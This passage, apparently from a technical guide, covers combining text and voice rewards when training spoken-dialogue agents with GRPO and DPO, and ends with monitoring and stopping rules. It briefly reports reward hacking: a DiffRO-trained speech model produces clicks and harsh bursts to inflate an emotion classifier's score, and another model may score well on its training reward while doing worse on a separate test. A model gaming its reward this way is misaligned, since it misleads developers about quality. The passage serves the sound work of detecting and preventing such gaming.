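$$\bar R=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p(k)$$

If the model gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, its average score is 4.4. Another reply with chances of 80% and 20% gets 4.2. Both would get a 4 if the model output only its most likely digit, but the averages rank the first reply higher. The developer still has to check that these finer differences match what people hear.

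With 100 independent items and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. That is small enough to identify a reward that ignores tone, but not to choose between two rewards with similar results.

Some of the replies should come from the agent the developer plans to train, because scripted replies are often clearly right or wrong, while the replies in a GRPO group may differ only slightly. The developer should repeat the test with new replies during training, because GRPO steers the agent towards whatever the reward overrates, including faults too rare to appear in the first test.

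## Combining rewards for words and voice

Developers usually have to use a reward for tone alongside rewards for accuracy, safety and clear speech. They can add the scores together or build separate preference pairs for each quality. They can also limit preference training to the words and teach the voice from recorded examples.

### Adding the scores together

*EchoChat* (2026) describes an agent for empathetic conversation that uses a sum. Its reward model rates the content of a reply from 0 to 5, and gives the voice a 1 if its emotion matches the user's state and a 0 if it doesn't. The combined reward is

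$$r=\omega_c\,r_{\text{content}}+\omega_a\,r_{\text{audio}},\qquad \omega_c+\omega_a=1$$

where $\omega_c$ and $\omega_a$ are the weights. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Without rescaling, a perfect content score would add 2.5 to the total and a perfect voice score only 0.5.

Even when two scores use the same scale, the one that varies more within a group has more influence on the ranking. Chen and colleagues had people rate repeated replies to the same prompts, and the ratings for VITA-Audio had a variance of 1.07 for content and 0.39 for sound. The standard deviations are therefore 1.03 and 0.62, so content would have about 1.7 times as much influence on an equally weighted sum.

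Adding the rewards can also hide useful differences between replies. Suppose GRPO compares two replies. One has good words and a flat voice, so it scores 1 for text and 0 for voice. The other has poor words and a warm voice, so it scores 0 for text and 1 for voice. Their totals are equal, so both get an advantage of zero and provide no training signal, even though the judges correctly identified the better words and the better voice.

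In *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better weights could solve the problem. They trained Step-Audio-2-mini, an open speech model, with GRPO on a weighted sum of a text reward and an emotion reward. The weights ranged from 2:1 in favour of text to 1:16 in favour of emotion. Giving emotion more weight improved the emotion scores but lowered the text scores, and none of these ratios removed the trade-off.

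Their alternative, ALPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and applies it only to the matching tokens. In the earlier example, the reply with good words and a flat voice would get +1 on its text tokens and −1 on its speech tokens, and the other reply would get the opposite. With the same rewards and training budget, ALPO did better than ordinary GRPO on most automatic measures. It also got the best subjective results of the trained versions, both from human listeners and in comparisons by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The listeners' ratings matter because one of the automatic emotion measures was also the training reward.

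ALPO changes which tokens get credit, but not the input each judge receives. A text judge without information about the user's tone will still rate the same wording highest whether the user is sincere or sarcastic.

Another option is to require both good content and good tone. The judge in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a conversation 1 if its content and timing are both acceptable, and 0 otherwise. A similar rule for content and tone would stop a warm voice from making up for a wrong answer. But the agent would get no credit for improving one quality while the other still fails, and it would learn nothing from a group of replies that all fail.

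### Separate preference pairs for each quality

Arora and colleagues avoided a combined score by building four sets of DPO pairs, 165,700 in total. The prompts came from about 300 hours of Switchboard calls.

| Quality | Pairs | How they chose the pair | What DPO adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 51,100 | A text judge's score and a check for repetition | Probability of the text |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | Highest and lowest score from UTMOS, an automatic estimate of speech quality | Probability of the speech, with the text fixed |
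| Intelligibility | 61,000 | Lowest WER and a clearly higher one | Probability of the speech, with the text fixed |
| Emotion | 21,600 | Closest and furthest emotional match to a human reply | Probability of the speech, with the text fixed |

For content, a preferred reply had to score above 6 out of 10 from the judge and contain little repetition. A rejected reply scored below 5 or was repetitive. For emotion, Arora and colleagues used emotion2vec, a model that represents the emotion in a voice as a list of numbers. They compared each recording with what the other person on the call actually said at that point. That person had heard the caller's tone, so the comparison gives some information about which emotion suited the conversation.

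No single pair requires a trade-off between words and voice. However, joint training updates the same model on a mix of the sets, so improving one quality can still harm another.

The table shows the results on a separate set of telephone conversations. Each figure in the second row comes from training only on that column's reward.

| Training | Text judge, out of 10 | UTMOS | WER | Emotion rank |
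|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One reward | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each reward was effective when used alone. Combining some of them also helped, since the three-reward mix had a much lower word error rate (WER) than training on the intelligibility reward alone. Adding an emotion reward to that mix raised WER by 0.7 percentage points.

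A lower emotion rank means the voice was closer to human speech. Training on emotion alone improved the rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but training on all four rewards worsened it to 3.00, even though the training data included emotion pairs and the agent's text score rose.

The comparison also included Moshi, with an average rank of 4.92, and a simpler end-to-end model, with 2.81. The five averages add up to 15, as expected if replies were ranked from 1 to 5. Ranks show the order of the systems but not the distance between them, so a fall to 3.00 could reflect many small differences in emotion or fewer large ones.

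#### Why the emotion rank got worse

Arora and colleagues suspect that the text judge favoured safe, generic replies, which leave less room for emotion. In one of their examples, a user describes a problem they had when they went into teaching. The person on the original call asks which grade the user taught, but the trained agent says, "Yeah, I think that's true." The judge's instructions partly support this explanation, because they list relevance, accuracy, completeness and conversational language, but not moving the conversation forward.

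The table doesn't isolate the content reward, though. It has no emotion rank for a model trained on content alone, or for the mix without emotion. Two other explanations are possible:

- **Audio quality.** The human recordings are telephone calls, and the audio-quality pairs favour cleaner speech. If emotion2vec partly responds to sound quality, cleaner speech would seem less like the human replies. Moshi had the highest UTMOS score, 3.34, and the worst emotion rank, which fits this explanation.
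- **Intelligibility.** These pairs may favour a plainer delivery, and there were nearly three times as many of them as emotion pairs. Emotion made up only 13% of the full mix.

Ranking the content-only model and the three-reward model would help distinguish between these explanations. Each result also comes from a single training run, and all the reported scores are automatic.

The emotion results are harder to interpret because the agent makes ten recordings of every reply and keeps the one with the lowest word error rate. This transcript-based selection affects the voice even when the training reward is for emotion. An auditor should check for steps like this in the deployed agent as well as in training.

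Arora and colleagues also trained a full-duplex agent that speaks in two-second blocks. DPO needs a probability for the whole reply, so they summed the log-probabilities of its blocks. The text judge's score barely changed, from 5.95 to 6.00, but overlap with the human replies rose from 19.8 to 23.1 on ROUGE-L, a word-matching measure. They report no emotion results for this version.

### Preferences for the words, examples for the voice

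Chen and colleagues do not apply preference updates to speech tokens. Wu and colleagues did the same for Moshi, but WavAlign gives a fuller argument for this choice, based on how judges, replies and training updates behave.

GRPO depends on how well a judge ranks replies to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and human raters put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied their reward, scored 0.50 for content and 0.15 for sound on VITA-Audio, and 0.58 and 0.29 on Kimi-Audio. Gemini 3 Flash did better on Kimi-Audio, with 0.70 and 0.51, so a developer with a better judge may have less reason to exclude speech tokens.

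The replies also varied less in sound than in content, so a group often contained no clearly better delivery to reinforce. The preference objectives put most of their training signal into text, leaving only a weak, noisy signal for speech.

Imitation gives more detailed guidance because a recorded reply provides a target for every speech token. WavAlign combines the two kinds of training in one loss:

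$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to imitate the text and speech of example replies, and $\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the GRPO loss on text tokens only. The SFT term keeps the voice close to natural recordings while GRPO changes the words.

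#### How the mix adapts

The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on the scores $R$ of the current group of replies:

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}}=0.8\times\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\times\min\left(1,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{4}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the best score in the group, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight changes around a score of 3, which counts as acceptable. The last factor is small when the scores are similar. It divides by 4 because that is the largest possible variance on a scale of 1 to 5. The 0.8 leaves imitation with at least a fifth of the weight.

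With $k=2$, a value chosen for illustration, scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 give GRPO a weight of 0.79. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give it about 0.10, and scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 less than 0.01. The developer then smooths the weight over time:

$$\lambda_t=0.1\,\lambda_t^{\text{raw}}+0.9\,\lambda_{t-1}$$

In training, the weight started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55. Under the formula, a steady weight of 0.35 requires an average score variance of at least 1.75, well above the variance of 1.07 in human ratings of VITA-Audio's content. Either Gemini's scores varied more than people's, or training made the replies more varied. Developers who copy this method would benefit from recording the variance as well as the weight, because inconsistent scoring by the judge could also give GRPO more influence.

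#### Results and remaining doubts

The table shows VITA-Audio's average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, and its expressiveness on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| Imitation only | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| GRPO on text tokens only | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive mix | 57.6 | 2.91 |

The adaptive mix also improved Kimi-Audio, raising its knowledge and reasoning score from 69.1 to 70.8 and its expressiveness score from 2.56 to 2.90. Combining the methods in one stage mattered. When Chen and colleagues instead trained VITA-Audio by imitation first and then with GRPO, its knowledge score fell to 47.4.

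A separate comparison supports limiting GRPO to text. With equal, fixed weights for imitation and GRPO, the model scored 52.6 on a set of reasoning tests and 2.60 on expressiveness when GRPO updated only text tokens, compared with 48.7 and 2.48 when it updated all tokens.

With WavAlign's adaptive mix, too, expressiveness was higher when GRPO updated only text tokens (2.92) than when it updated all tokens (2.50). Without smoothing, the text-only version scored 2.53, so much of WavAlign's gain in expressiveness depends on changing the mix slowly.

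Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the reward and graded expressiveness, so the expressiveness scores could overstate the improvement. A blind comparison by human raters gives independent support: they found the trained VITA-Audio more natural for 66.2% of 80 items and the original for 20.0%. But they compared only those two versions, so the result doesn't show which part of the method helped.

A model trained by imitation can learn only the kinds of delivery in its examples. Imitation also treats one recording as correct, even though several deliveries might suit the conversation. When Lin and colleagues trained their model this way, the similarity of its speech to the target emotion levelled off early and then fell slightly, while its text continued to improve.

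ALPO's success is evidence that reinforcing speech tokens can sometimes help. In the same study, it got better subjective results than a hybrid that followed WavAlign in applying GRPO only to text. ALPO's emotion reward compared each reply with a matching recording and with typical speech in the target emotion, whereas WavAlign relied on a general audio judge. Reinforcing speech tokens is therefore more promising when the developer has suitable reference recordings. Without those recordings or a judge that can reliably rank deliveries, it makes more sense to apply GRPO only to text, as WavAlign does.

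### When the emotion reward dominates

Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *HPRO* that a strong emotion reward can raise a text-to-speech system's emotion scores while making its speech harder to understand. Their system represents content and style separately, and uses an ASR-based reward for content and emotion rewards for style.

When Nie and colleagues removed the content rewards, WER rose from 4.02% to 13.61%. Similarity to the target emotion also fell, from 0.672 to 0.584, the lowest value in the comparison. Training with emotion rewards alone can therefore go badly wrong, but the model didn't trade clarity for emotion as expected. It may have scored well on its training reward while doing worse on the separate test of emotion.

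*VoiceTTA* shows the trade-off more clearly. Training on style rewards alone gave a word error rate (WER) of 7.04% and a similarity to the reference voice of 0.67. Adding an intelligibility reward cut the WER to 3.12% and lowered similarity only slightly, to 0.64.

Listeners can also notice damage that WER misses. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) studied DiffRO, a text-to-speech method that adjusts the model directly to raise its score from an emotion classifier. The model learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants because they raised that score. Listeners rated its emotion at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for a model trained by imitation, but rated its naturalness lower, at 3.61 compared with 3.72. The confidence intervals overlap for both ratings, so the differences are uncertain.

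Wang and colleagues made the classifier harder to fool by training it with less certain emotion labels, mixed recordings and small distortions of its internal representations. With the new classifier as the reward, the emotion rating rose to 3.78 and the naturalness rating to 3.81. The same 20 listeners rated 50 samples from each system, so the results are useful evidence that a better reward can improve both emotion and naturalness.

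Nie and colleagues also improved both intelligibility and emotional expression by adding rewards in stages. They first rewarded short stretches of sound, then added rewards for words, and finally for the emotion of the whole sentence. Compared with imitation alone, word error rate (WER) fell from 5.42% to 4.02%, and emotional similarity rose from 0.641 to 0.672. Developers can therefore require intelligible speech without giving up expression. Setting a WER limit is safer than rewarding every small reduction in WER, because those rewards can favour a monotone voice.

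### The missing controlled comparison

A brief search found no published study that trains the same model once with a transcript-based reward and once with an audio reward, then compares the two versions on contrastive pairs. WavAlign compares ways of choosing which tokens to train, and ALPO compares ways of assigning credit, but neither compares the two rewards this way.

The closest evidence comes from *ParaBridge* (2026), which trains a speech model to imitate a teacher that receives the user's audio. Replacing that teacher with one that receives a transcript and a written description of the vocal cues lowered performance substantially more than changing the form of the training loss did. This suggests that the descriptions left out something useful. But the model learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to training with rewards.

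A developer could run the missing experiment with three copies of one model, all trained on the same recordings:

| Copy | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The words of the user and the agent |
| Transcript and label | The same words and the user's true tone |
| Audio | Recordings of the user and the agent |

Comparing the transcript copy with the labelled copy would show how much it helps to know the user's tone. Comparing the labelled copy with the audio copy would mainly show how much it helps to judge the agent's delivery, although the two judges might also differ in skill. The developer should repeat each run several times and compare the copies after they have moved equally far from the starting model, since a reward that changed the model more could otherwise look more harmful for that reason alone.

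### What to monitor and when to stop

Before training, the developer should measure the starting model on each test and decide how large a drop is acceptable. Tracking the total reward isn't enough, because it can rise while one of its parts falls.

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Each reward separately | One falls while the total rises |
| Variation within each group of replies | Scores are nearly equal, or every reply is poor |
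| Contrastive pairs passed, and the score $D$ | Results fall below those of the starting model |
| WER on a fixed set of replies | Speech becomes harder to transcribe |
| Pitch spread on the same replies | It narrows for both cheerful and sad replies |
| Generic replies | More replies would suit almost any user |
| An audio judge not used in training | Its score stalls or falls while the reward rises |
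| Knowledge and safety tests | Scores fall below the agreed limits |
| Blind listening tests | People prefer the starting model |

The developer can find generic replies by asking a text judge to score each reply twice, once with its own conversation and once with someone else's. "Yeah, I know, I know" might fit both equally well. A rising average score from the usual text judge won't reveal that replies are generic, as Arora and colleagues' examples show.

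The developer can run the automatic tests on every saved version of the model. Listening tests take longer, so the developer can reserve them for large jumps in reward, disagreements between the automatic measures, and the final candidate.

A small change in the number of contrastive pairs an agent passes may be noise. Suppose an agent takes the same 200 pairs at two points in training, and the second time it fails 20 that it had passed and passes 10 that it had failed. The net loss is 10 pairs, or five percentage points. The margin of error is roughly $2\sqrt{20+10}\approx11$ pairs, so the drop could be due to chance. If the agent had newly failed 30 pairs instead of 20, the net loss of 20 would exceed the margin of about 13.

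Developers can use these stopping rules:

- Stop immediately if the agent produces garbled speech or fails a critical safety test.
- Stop if any other measure falls past its limit, by more than the margin of error, at two checks in a row.
- Stop if the reward keeps rising over several checks but the separate audio judge and the contrastive pairs show no improvement.

After stopping, the developer should go back to the last version that met every limit, even if a later version has a higher reward. More preference training doesn't always improve a model. In the Korean text-to-speech experiment, listeners rated the model lower after the third round than after the second.

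What to change before restarting depends on the cause of the problem. If the agent has become less sensitive to tone, the developer can give the text judge the user's true tone or increase the drift penalty. If the voice has become flat, the WER reward is a likely cause. If it has become exaggerated or unclear, the emotion reward may be too strong. The final check should use new contrastive pairs, because repeatedly choosing models on the same pairs inflates their scores.
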